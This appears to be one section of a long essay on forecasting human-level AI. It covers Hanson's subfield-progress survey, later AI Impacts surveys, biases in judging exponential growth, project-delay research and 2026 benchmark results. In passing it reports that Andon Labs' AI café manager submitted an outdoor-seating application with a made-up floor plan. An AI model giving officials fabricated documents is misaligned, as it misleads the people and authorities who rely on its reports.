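Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and warns against citing it uncritically, but later experiments do not depend on it. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele gave 227 Swiss students an explicit growth rate (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021), so there was no doubt about the right answer. The students, mostly from subjects such as law, medicine and architecture, answered without a calculator. One group read that 974 people had an infectious disease and that the number was growing by 26 percent a day, then estimated the number after thirty days.

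The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90 percent of the group answered too low. Adding 26 percent of the original 974 people each day would give about 8,600, so the typical student's answer was much closer to linear growth than to the actual growth. A second group read that the number doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median answer was 256,000. In the first group, 83 percent thought that most other participants had answered too low, so knowing about the problem was not enough to avoid it.

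People extend a trend more accurately when it looks like a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* underestimated an epidemic far less when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth looks straight. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that turning a growing series into a shrinking one also reduced the error considerably. A speech researcher who thinks in falling error rates may therefore judge progress better than one who thinks in rising abilities.

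All this makes direct forecasts look doubtful, because they require people to imagine future growth. Respondents don't have to do that when they recall the fraction. But if progress is exponential on their scale, extrapolating at a constant rate leads to the same mistake the students made, even if every respondent recalls the past perfectly.

### Judging the distance still to go

The distance to human level has no clear unit. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson published his question, pointed out that ordinary distance is measured in feet or metres but scientific progress is not. If intelligence depends on many insights that are about equally hard to find, a researcher can meaningfully say that the field has found 5 percent of them. The percentage means much less if intelligence depends on a few deep laws, because the field might have none of them today and most of them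 in ten years.

People's estimates of the distance also change as they work. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from about 2023, argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only gradually. Its main example is self-driving cars. Several did well in a 2007 competition, but sixteen years and millions of driverless miles later, they were still not ready for general use, according to the post. Engineers had to get a car to stay in its lane before they could learn how it copes with blowing rubbish, and they needed many more miles before it met fire engines at an emergency. Hardly anyone foresaw that people would stop the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

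Hanson's rule about old definitions doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps the list of tasks the same but researchers can still discover that a task on it is harder than they thought. If a subfield has come 20 percent of the way in ten years, it has 40 years to go at that rate. If researchers then discover that the remaining work is twice as large, the fraction falls to 11 percent and the wait becomes 80 years, even though the subfield has lost no progress.

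Sometimes the remaining work shrinks instead. Second Thoughts acknowledges that people once assumed a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, and later that it would need substantial reasoning to do well in a school biology exam, but both turned out to be easier. If half of the remaining work in the example proved unnecessary, the fraction would rise to 33 percent and the wait would fall to 20 years. Respondents cannot know about undiscovered difficulties, which make the forecast wait too short, or undiscovered shortcuts, which make it too long.

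If researchers had raised their estimates of the total work needed for human-level AI as fast as they made progress, the implied times would have stayed about the same from one large survey to the next. The median implied time fell between 2016 and 2023, which suggests that they raised their estimates more slowly than that, although a faster pace of progress could have shortened the times even if the remaining work seemed to grow.

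### The 90 percent syndrome

Engineers face a similar problem when they report how much of a project they have finished. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes projects that reach about 90 percent completion on schedule, then stall, and end up taking about twice as long as planned. A senior manager at one company said its products took 225 percent of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85 percent.

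One of their cases is a computer chip project with a 34-week schedule. At the deadline, the team appeared to have completed 79 percent of the work. At that rate, the rest would have taken nine more weeks. But tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, and tests of the second revealed more, so the team revised the design twice. They finished 47 weeks after the deadline, in week 81. Measured by time, the project had been only 42 percent complete at the deadline.

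Ford and Sterman attribute such delays largely to errors that go unnoticed until a later stage. Until then, the faulty work counts as finished, and other people build on it. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, studied the problem with a computer simulation, which he applied to a NASA software project. He found that two causes worked together. Managers had underestimated the project, and they could not measure progress precisely because much of it was hard to see.

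AI researchers can make the same mistake when a method works in the laboratory but later fails in ordinary use. The fraction is then too high and the forecast too short. If a reported 5 percent were as inflated as the chip team's 79 percent, the true fraction would be about 2.7 percent, and the forecast would rise from 380 years to roughly 730. But the engineers had a deadline, and Ford and Sterman found that deadline pressure leads people to check their work less thoroughly. Someone answering an anonymous survey about a whole field has less reason to hurry or to make the figures look good, so the error may well be smaller.

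### Why the answers may still be useful

Specialists know things about their area that other people don't. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias, after seeing a video of a robot hand, called Aaron Dollar's answer of less than 1 percent for robotic grasping implausibly low. Dollar had spent his career in that field and would have known which objects the hand could not pick up. The question also doesn't ask him for a date, so he cannot fall back on a conventional answer such as 25 years.

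Errors may also cancel when enough people answer. Suppose everyone is judging the same subfield and each person's total time, T/f, is typically wrong by a factor of two, too high as often as too low. If the errors are independent, the median of 107 answers, the number AI Impacts used from 2016, would typically be off by less than a tenth. With fifteen answers, as on Hanson's list, it would be off by about a quarter. This is a strong argument against dismissing the method just because individual answers are imprecise.

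A larger survey does not cancel errors that respondents share. The group of Swiss students that read a daily growth rate was slightly larger than the 2016 sample, but its median estimate was still too low by a factor of more than sixty. If most researchers misremember the starting level in the same direction, or overlook the same difficulty, surveying more of them will make the estimated fraction more consistent but still wrong.

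### Checking the answers against records

AI Impacts did not compare the fractions it collected with records of earlier performance, so its results can't show whether researchers recalled them correctly. The research on memory, epidemics and engineering projects suggests which errors are likely but can't establish how large they are in AI.

A direct test would use areas with long records, such as speech recognition, where researchers can test old systems, new systems and people on the same recordings. Researchers who entered the area in different years would estimate the error rate when they started, the current error rate and the human error rate, all without looking anything up. Asking for the three rates separately would show which ones they get wrong.

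Suppose a subfield's error rate was 40 percent ten years ago and is 20 percent now, and the human error rate is 5 percent. The subfield has covered 20 of the 35 points, or 57 percent, and would reach human level in another 7.5 years at a constant pace. A researcher who remembers the old error rate as 30 percent would report 40 percent progress, which would double the implied remaining time to 15 years.

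The test would work best if the organisers showed a randomly chosen half of the researchers the old results before asking for the fraction. Any difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much poor memory affects the forecast. Asking the same people again five years later would show how their view of human level changes. A single test set covers only part of what a subfield studies, so good recall of error rates would not prove that researchers can judge the whole area. Poor recall would be more informative, because people who can't remember a number they once worked to improve are unlikely to be better at estimating a distance that nobody has measured.

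## From separate subfields to human-level AI

Even if every researcher recalled the fraction perfectly and every subfield kept its pace, constant-rate extrapolation would only produce a separate date for each subfield. The last step is to turn those dates into a single date for human-level AI.

Six areas from Hanson's list show how much that date depends on the number of subfields that must reach human level. The table assumes a look-back period of twenty years and gives the years remaining from the day each person answered.

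| Area | Recalled fraction | Years to go | Areas at human level by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Language | 20% | 80 | 2 of 6 |
| Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | 3 of 6 |
| Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | 4 of 6 |
| Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Over 1,980 | 5 of 6 |
| Explanations that people can understand | Less than 0.5% | Over 3,980 | 6 of 6 |

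Three of the six areas reach human level within 180 years, but it takes more than 3,980 years, at least 22 times as long, for all six to do so. The median is 280 years, the midpoint between the middle two values.

### Half, most or all

AI Impacts uses the median as its rule, but acknowledges that this is "not a perfect proxy" for human-level AI. Hanson expected human-level AI to need most subfields, and therefore to come later.

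How much later depends on what "most" means. If the fifteen usable answers on Hanson's list are sorted by years to go, the median is 372 years from 2020. Requiring four fifths of the answers instead of half adds only four years, because so many people said 5 percent. Requiring one more answer raises the total to at least 1,973 years.

The 2016 survey has a similar tail, with four of its 107 implied times over 1,000 years. If human-level AI required progress in every area that respondents named, both surveys would imply that it is more than a thousand years away. Whether it requires half of the areas or all of them therefore affects the forecast more than the tenfold difference between the two surveys' medians.

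If human-level AI requires every area to reach human level, the forecast depends entirely on the slowest area, where small errors in the estimated fraction of progress made matter most. Asking about more areas can also only make the forecast later, even if the extra areas have little to do with general intelligence.

### Which answers to count

AI Impacts left out finished areas in the 2016 survey. Doing the same in the six-area example, where constraint satisfaction is finished, raises the median from 280 to 380 years. Removing the shortest times never lowers a median. The effect was small in the actual surveys because few areas had finished, but it grows as more areas finish.

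Suppose someone repeats the survey after 80 years, when language has just reached human level and the other areas have kept their pace. The median across all six areas is then 200 years, 80 less than before, as it should be. Excluding the two finished areas raises the median to at least 1,100 years, so the forecast moves centuries further away even though every unfinished area has come closer to human level.

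An estimate of when half of all subfields will reach human level should include finished subfields, with zero years to go. Leaving them out gives an estimate of when half of the unfinished ones will be done. Once more than half of all subfields are finished, the median time remaining is zero, and by this rule human-level AI has already arrived.

The published medians also give every answer equal weight, so areas with more respondents count more. The 107 answers from 2016 covered 42 areas. If five people answer for an area with 20 years to go, and one person answers for each of two areas with 200 years to go, the median answer is 20 years, although only one of the three areas will be finished by then. Some of the areas also overlap. AI Impacts has separate entries for "Deep learning" and "Deep neural networks", and for computer vision, visual perception and image processing.

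*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) shows how much such overlaps can affect overall rankings. It averaged the scores of 51 AI models on twelve benchmarks of spatial and physical reasoning. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, and merging each pair into one moved 22 models by three or more places in the overall ranking.

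### Which areas human-level AI needs

Human-level AI may require progress in only a few subfields. In 2015 Grace suggested that researchers might expect a small number of fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills, which would explain why their direct forecasts were much shorter than the times implied by Hanson's list. If language alone were enough, the table would give 80 years. But not every subfield would be enough. Computers had surpassed people at constraint satisfaction by the early 1990s, and this didn't enable them to hold a conversation or pick up a cup.

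On the other hand, AI Impacts points out that some necessary subfields may not exist yet. Nobody can report a fraction for those, so they are missing from every survey. The 2016 survey also missed some existing areas, such as analogical reasoning. If we added a seventh area to the six in the table, and it took longer than 380 years, the median would rise from 280 to 380 years.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a similar gap in benchmarks. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but the benchmarks METR studied mostly don't test the skills these jobs require.

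A survey question can also specify what share of human tasks AI must be able to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports on a survey that asked when AI would be able to complete given percentages of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. For narrow AI, the survey asked when many systems could do so collectively. Its designers did not think a broadly capable system could be able to do only 50 percent of human tasks.

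The median rule does not account for this difference between one system and many. Half of the subfields could reach human level through separate programs, none of which could do another's work. An office with one program for timetables and another for transcribing speech would still need someone to find out why staff were missing meetings.

Hanson expects intelligence to consist of many tools, none of them fully general. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he argued that in industry and education most of the value comes from many specific tools and relatively little from the most general ones. If AI is similar, success in one area will help little in the next, and people will have to build the missing tools for each area. He acknowledged that others believe in a "mother lode" of a few powerful, undiscovered ideas, but he saw no good reason to think that intelligence is so simple.

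### One method in many areas

Listing a separate date for each area assumes that the areas progress independently. If each of six independent areas has an even chance of reaching human level by a certain year, the chance that all six have done so by then is 1 in 64, and the chance that at least one has is 63 in 64. If the six areas instead rely on one method and succeed or fail together, both chances are 1 in 2. A shared method therefore brings the first and last dates closer together, and it matters less whether human-level AI needs half of the areas or all of them.

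Large language models are the best example so far. Their developers began with text, but these models now also write software, answer questions about images and operate computers. They have also spread into robotics. Navasardyan and Davtyan note that developers of models for robotics and spatial tasks usually start with an existing general model and train it further. A roboticist looking back over the twenty years before 2016 could not have included this method in a recalled fraction, because it came from outside robotics.

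Test scores also suggest that abilities in different areas advance together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compares 156 language models on ten benchmarks and finds that a single factor explains 75 percent of the variation. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyses twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks that take several steps. Models that did well on any one benchmark tended to do well on every other. About half of the variation in the leading factor was associated with a model's release date, as expected if newer models improve in many areas at once.

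A single general ability doesn't fully explain how models' scores differ across benchmarks. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a new benchmark slightly better than one factor did, at least with the simple linear methods that worked best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability score predicts most benchmark results well, but it also reports that Anthropic's Claude models were often strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

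Two areas can also advance at similar rates while one remains far behind the other. In July 2025, METR compared AI systems' time horizons across several areas. In coding, competition mathematics and science questions, the horizons ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more and doubled every two to six months. For tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that AI systems were about two years behind on these tasks.

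If a system's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows fiftyfold in slightly less than two years. Under constant-rate extrapolation with a twenty-year look-back, an area that has come 20 percent of the way to human level has 80 years to go, while an area at 0.4 percent, a fiftieth of that, has 4,980. Time horizons and recalled fractions are different scales, but if areas improve exponentially at the same rate, the last may reach human level only a few years after the first.

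### Physical skills

That condition does not hold for driving. METR estimated that the distance or time Tesla's self-driving software could drive between failures doubled about every 20 months, while the time horizon in competition mathematics doubled about every three months. At Tesla's rate, closing a fiftyfold gap would take more than nine years, even if the leading area stopped improving. The estimates are noisy, and METR used a different method for Tesla, but the difference in pace is large. METR also thinks that when AI can automate the whole economy probably depends on progress in the last skills to be automated, which favours requiring all areas to reach human level rather than half of them.

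Some evidence suggests that general methods help with physical work. Navasardyan and Davtyan analysed their twelve physical benchmarks and found that the main component had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' general ability with language and images. This general ability made up roughly half of what the benchmarks had in common. However, ten of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests and the other two require the model to mark a point in an image, so a model could get full marks for showing where a cup would fit on a shelf without being able to put it there.

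Researchers expected research and mathematics, more than physical work, to be among the last things AI could do. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and for six of them the forecast was more than ten years until there was a 50% chance that AI could do the task. Five of the six were in research and mathematics, including solving a famous open problem, at 27 years. The other was physical, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, at 17 years. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, respondents most often chose one in computing or mathematics.

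Physical skills may still explain part of the long gap between the forecasts for HLMI and those for full automation of labor. In the preprint of their article, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may think of physical manipulation when they read about occupations, but not when they read about tasks. If so, many respondents left some of the slowest-improving areas out of their HLMI forecasts.

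### Researchers who named the whole field

One way to avoid combining subfields is to ask about AI as a whole. Some respondents in 2016 in effect answered that question by naming "machine learning" or "deep learning" as their area. AI Impacts guessed that these broad answers might be a better guide to general AI, and compared them with answers from respondents who named a narrower area, such as robotics or natural language processing. The median implied time was 32 years from 2020 for the broad answers and 44 for the narrow ones.

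Researchers' answers about machine learning as a whole give an earlier date for human-level performance than the typical answer about a single subfield. The date for the whole field should be later if it reaches human level only when every subfield has. Even a method that advanced every subfield at the same pace would only make the two dates equal.

The group sizes that AI Impacts reports are inconsistent. It lists 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, a total of 139, but says that it used only 107 of the 111 answers it received. Its two groups by experience, of 69 and 38 people, add up to 107. Someone may have copied the 69 from the experience comparison into the count of broad answers, in which case there were 37 broad answers. Alternatively, 32 people may have been counted as both broad and narrow. The medians could still be right, but the 12-year difference is weak evidence until someone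 recounts the groups.

If the difference is real, the wording may have caused it. The question defined human level by "the tasks studied in this area", which is fairly clear for speech recognition but not for machine learning as a whole. Some people may have thought only of the standard tests in their field. Hanson's idea that people overlook difficulties when they think in broad terms would also explain why the broad answers implied earlier dates. The only broad answer on his own list does not show this effect. Margaret Boden's 5 percent, given for no particular subfield, implies 375 years from 2020, three more than the median.

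## What the subfield estimates predicted for 2026, and what happened

The oldest answers on Hanson's list date from 2012, long enough ago to compare their predictions with what AI systems can now do. If a researcher recalls a subfield covering a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, a constant pace would bring the total to f(1 + n/20) after another n years. Mitchell's estimate of 5 percent for analogical reasoning therefore implies 8.5 percent by 2026.

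That figure is hard to check because it counts from the state of the field in 1992. The implied time gives a prediction that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of the 1990s. A subfield with 380 years to go in 2012 should have covered 14/380, or 3.7 percent, of the remaining distance by 2026. In general,

share of the remaining distance covered = years since the answer / implied time

The table applies both calculations to six answers.

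| Area | Answer | Predicted fraction in 2026 | Share of the remaining distance covered since the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell) | 5% in 2012 | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Knowledge representation (Shanahan) | 10% in 2012 | 17% | 7.8% |
| Language (Cardie) | 20% in 2013 | 33% | 16% |
| Language (Kautz) | 10% in 2016 | 15% | 5.6% |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar) | Less than 1% in 2014 | Less than 1.6% | About 0.6% at most |
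| Explanations that people can understand (Husfeldt) | Less than 0.5% in 2017 | Less than 0.73% | About 0.2% at most |

The large surveys implied much faster progress. A subfield with the 2016 median implied time of 40 years should have covered a quarter of the remaining distance by 2026. One with the 2023 median of 19 years should have covered 16 percent in three years.

### Language

When Norvig spoke to Hanson in 2014, machine translation had just become usable and deeper question answering still had far to go. Language models now answer questions that would take a professional hours. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviews several tests of this ability, including OpenAI's GDPval, a set of well-defined computer tasks from 44 occupations, such as estate agent and financial adviser. At its release in September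 2025, the best models outperformed human professionals about 40 percent of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in less than 5 percent of cases.

People graded the original answers, while AI systems graded the later ones and may favor work by other AI systems. But less than a year earlier, the AI graders still preferred the human work, so Wiblin is confident that the models have improved a great deal.

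AI models do much worse on longer and less tidy work. AA-Briefcase, a newer test, gives a model a month's work in a field such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who want different things. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it fully completed only about 3 percent of the tasks.

Kautz's answer implies that about 94 percent of the distance left in 2016 still remains. That is hard to believe even if AA-Briefcase is the better test, because in 2016 no program could have started an AA-Briefcase task or written a sensible page about it. Cardie's answer implies that 84 percent of the distance left in 2013 still remains. This also seems to understate progress, though less clearly if most of the difficulty lies in long projects.

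If the language subfield has covered half of the distance that remained in 2013, Cardie's 20 percent would now be 60 percent, a gain of about three points a year instead of one. At that pace, human-level performance would be 13 years away from 2026, rather than the 67 years implied by her original answer.

### Video description

Judges accepted 26.7 percent of the sentences from the video-description program that Hanson admired in 2012 as true, and 7.9 percent as describing a salient event. Hanson's estimate of 5 to 10 percent for the areas he knew best implies that those areas should have covered between 3.7 and 7.8 percent of the remaining distance to human level by 2026. If this also applied to video description, a perfect score meant human level, and equal gains on the test took equal time, judges would now accept 29 to 32 percent of sentences as true and 11 to 15 percent as describing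 a salient event. General models that accept video describe simple clips correctly far more often than that.

This was a single demonstration on simple videos, however, and Hanson never gave a fraction for video description. A fair comparison would have current models and people describe the 2012 clips, and judges rate the sentences without knowing who or what wrote each one. People would score below 100 percent on salience, because two viewers of the same clip may disagree about what matters in it. If people's sentences were judged salient 60 percent of the time, the old system's 7.9 percent would have been 13 percent of the way from zero to human level.

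### Analogical reasoning

A reader who returned to Hanson's post years later asked whether newer methods had changed the outlook for Mitchell's field. The reader gave the example of arithmetic with word vectors, in which a program represents words as lists of numbers, subtracts "man" from "king", adds "woman" and gets a result close to "queen". The reader put the advance at less than 15 percent. Even 5 percent would be more than the 3.5 points predicted from Mitchell's answer for the fourteen years to 2026.

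A stronger example comes from mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, the question of how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. The proof relied on a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known. Seeing that a tool from one area fits a problem in another is a large part of what researchers mean by analogy.

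How the model found the proof makes this harder to interpret. According to Wiblin, it listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until only one was left. A system that can draw on the whole mathematical literature can try many more combinations than a person can, so it may not need much insight into which ones are promising. Mitchell's field also studies how people recognise a familiar pattern in an unfamiliar situation after seeing it once or twice, and a proof is little evidence of progress on that. The prediction of 8.5 percent looks low, but we can't tell by how much from a single proof.

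### Grasping and explanation

Dollar's answer for robotic grasping has fared better. Large language models have helped roboticists, but most of the recent gains are in work that doesn't involve handling objects. For example, when Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm, the system found suppliers for electricity and broadband and applied for outdoor seating, but it hired two people to make the coffee.

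In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' combined forecast gave AI at least even odds of being able to fold laundry within ten years, and the same for assembling LEGO from instructions. If grasping kept improving at the pace Dollar estimated, it would still be less than 2 percent of the way to human level in 2033. Both could be right if folding laundry and assembling LEGO are a very small part of what human hands can do. But Dollar saw progress speeding up in 2014, so he had no reason to expect a constant pace.

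How well Husfeldt's estimate for explanation held up depends on what counts as an explanation. Husfeldt spoke of explanations that people can understand, and current language models write clear explanations of almost anything. By that standard, less than 0.73 percent is far too low. But a clear explanation can be false, or it can be true of the world and unrelated to why the system acted as it did. Andon Labs' AI café manager submitted an application for outdoor seating with a floor plan it had made up. If an explanation has to give the real reasons for a decision, clear writing doesn't prove progress, and Husfeldt's figure is much harder to dismiss.

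### Why a benchmark score is not a recalled fraction

GDPval and AA-Briefcase both test office work that consists mostly of reading and writing. GDPval's results suggest that AI is past human level, but on AA-Briefcase AI completes only 3 percent of the tasks. Neither result is a recalled fraction, which would also require a starting level, a human level and a scale on which equal steps take equal time.

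Vending-Bench 2 comes closer, because it has an earlier score, a later score and an estimate of human performance. A model receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. In mid-2025 models typically finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. The test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000.

| Scale | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | Time to $60,000 at the past year's pace |
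|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.8% of the way | 16% of the way | 5.6 years |
| Logarithm of dollars | 14% of the way | 63% of the way | 9 months |

The same results are consistent with either several years or several months remaining. Some recent models also earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, whereas the most profitable strategy is cutthroat. Their lower scores may therefore not mean that they were less capable.

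Benchmarks favour the kinds of work in which AI improves fastest, which is a better defence of the old estimates than the choice of scale. AI developers make the fastest progress where software can check answers automatically, because they can then train a model on huge numbers of problems. Benchmarks also need answers that are easy to check. Hanson asked researchers to judge their whole subfield, which includes a great deal of work that no benchmark measures.

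Experiments outside the laboratory support this. The Stockholm café started with $18,000 and had $2,000 left after two months. Its AI manager sometimes forgot to order food and once bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Most new cafés with human owners fail too, and a few years ago no AI system could have opened one. But Wiblin points out that nobody can yet measure whether AI is improving faster or slower at this sort of work than at well-defined tasks. If it is improving more slowly, benchmarks overstate AI's recent progress as well as its current ability.

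The defender could also cite Hanson's condition, from the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. General language models are a very different tool from those of 2012, so this condition would excuse the wrong predictions. But it would also undermine the forecast itself, because a forecast of several centuries has to hold through many changes of method, and a major one came within its first ten years.

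### Measured changes of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, provides a measurement in place of the half-career question. According to Wiblin, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived. He adds that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI itself, using data to December 2025, estimates that the best score has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before.

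For a researcher looking back over the four years to September 2026, that break falls exactly halfway. By Wiblin's figures, the half-career ratio would be between 2 and 3 on the index's scale. If the pace then stays at its new level, constant-rate extrapolation overestimates the wait by a third to a half, because it averages the slow years with the fast ones.

This acceleration is far too small to shorten Hanson's forecast from centuries to decades. If analogical reasoning had progressed at Mitchell's pace until September 2024 and twice as fast after that, it would be at 9 percent by 2026, with about 180 years to go. At three times the pace, it would be at 9.5 percent, with about 120 years to go, compared with 366 at the old pace. Getting a forecast of a few decades from her answer requires assuming that progress had already sped up before 2022, that it will speed up again, or that her 5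 percent estimate was too low.

METR's time horizon for software work has also sped up. It doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has since doubled about every four months, so it now grows eightfold a year instead of a little over threefold. The doubling rate has risen by a factor of 1.75, close to Epoch AI's figure for its index.

The time horizon has become difficult to measure just as it has become most interesting. The best models now complete many tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR has too few longer tasks to tell how much further they can go. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The measure also has limits that longer tasks would not remove:

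- It covers clearly specified work in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, which is probably what AI does best.
- The people who set the human times had never seen the code before. Someone who worked with it every day might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks. That would put the models back by 3.3 doublings, or about thirteen months at the current pace, but it would not change the pace itself.
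- Success half the time does not mean that a second attempt will usually work. METR's rule of thumb is that, at this level of difficulty, a model always completes a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

Progress briefly seemed to accelerate further in 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Claude Mythos Preview advanced by six months' worth of normal progress in three months. Progress seems to have returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, while Anthropic developed the successor. Wiblin suspects that Mythos jumped ahead because it was unusually large, possibly five times the size of Anthropic's previous best models. If so, similar jumps should follow whenever a company trains a much larger model from scratch, with progress at the old pace in between. He acknowledges that two data points aren't enough to confirm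 this. Epoch AI's finding that its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024 also suggests that progress sped up once and has not kept accelerating.

Progress has not accelerated further, even though AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80 percent of its merged code and that each employee ships eight times as much code as eighteen months earlier. But even a company with unlimited code would have to wait for chips to run its experiments. One researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks to shared code and better tools. Yet Wiblin comments that these improvements have only kept progress roughly constant over the decade. If AI problems get harder as fast as researchers' tools improve, a constant pace is a more reasonable assumption than the tools alone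 would suggest.

### The record of direct forecasts

Hanson's method should be judged against direct forecasts, which have also changed a great deal. The table shows the year by which each large survey's combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

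The HLMI forecast moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years in the roughly fifteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT was released. A change that large in so short a time means the method had left out something important, even though forecasters should revise their views after a surprise. Extrapolation from subfields was no more stable. Its median date moved from 2056 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2023 survey, and the HLMI forecast also moved by fourteen years over that period.

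Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year between 2022 and 2023, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Over the same period, respondents apparently came to expect human-level AI thirteen years sooner without expecting the steps towards it much sooner. Of the 18 tasks included in the surveys since 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys than in the first.

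Some of these dates already look too late. In October 2023, respondents expected AI to take more than ten years to produce publishable mathematical theorems. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came two and a half years later. This is only one result, but most respondents did not expect AI to do this kind of work so soon. They also gave even odds that AI could build a complete website for processing payments by 2028. In December 2025, programmers were already reporting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had built whole apps and computer games from one short prompt. Because these were users' reports rather than tests, they don't show that the model could have built a secure payment site.

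Opinion outside the surveys has shifted in both directions. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin says that forecast timelines shortened early that year, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then became longer than they had been before those models. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Experts who state a date can respond to new evidence within weeks, so direct forecasts are quicker to correct than a twenty-year average, but also more easily influenced by a passing mood.

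### What Hanson has said since 2019

In the 2019 interview, AI Impacts asked Hanson whether his timeline was still roughly the same, and summarized his answer as AI being "probably at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away". He argued that a field that has taken many years to get halfway is unlikely to cover the rest in the next five. He also said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was almost there. He wanted to see, among other work, a record of how many US jobs machines had taken over, as a possible measure of AI progress.

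Hanson's later forecasts rely on that kind of economic measure, not on the survey of subfields. His article *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, gives a median date of roughly 2150. He has "wide uncertainty" about the date but is "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years", and offers to bet on that.

Part of his reason is personal. In 1983 he read about impressive new AI demonstrations, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left his physics degree for Silicon Valley. He now thinks that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people misjudge how far away human-level AI is because their own minds feel simpler than they are.

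Hanson's date of 2150 is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 implied by his survey's median, but it is not necessarily a revision. The survey asked only about ordinary AI research, while his date covers both language models and brain emulations, and he considers emulations slightly more likely to reach human level first.

In another post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson argues that time may run out. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and expects the economy to shrink after population peaks in about thirty years. How much innovation would the shrinking economy still produce? Suppose that the economy would otherwise have doubled every D years and instead halves every H years. If the economy starts at size 1, its total output over the whole decline is H/ln 2. A growing economy produces (D/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1) in T years. Setting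 the two equal gives

T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

With D = 23.9 and H = 60, T is 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar rate of growth, followed by a pause of perhaps several centuries. The total is 58 years' worth if the halving time is 30 years, and 92 if it is 120 years.

Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before the pause, but the survey makes it look nearly hopeless. His figures count from about 2023, when, by Mitchell's answer, analogical reasoning would have been at about 8 percent. Another 58 to 92 years at her pace would bring it to between 22 and 31 percent. At Cardie's pace, language would need about 69 more years and would barely finish in time if the economy halved every 60 years.

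Other accounts of Hanson's views give similar timelines. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, by his opponent in a debate, reports that he thinks human-level AI could take a hundred years, based on how quickly machines replace human workers. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the world economy to start growing much faster "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continue. Hanson also discussed human-level AI within 60 to 90 years on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, as well as why chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of AI's performance in the economy.

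Recent progress does not seem to have impressed him much. In *AI is Acceleration*, he writes that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about the social impact of AI, but the post gives no date for human-level AI.

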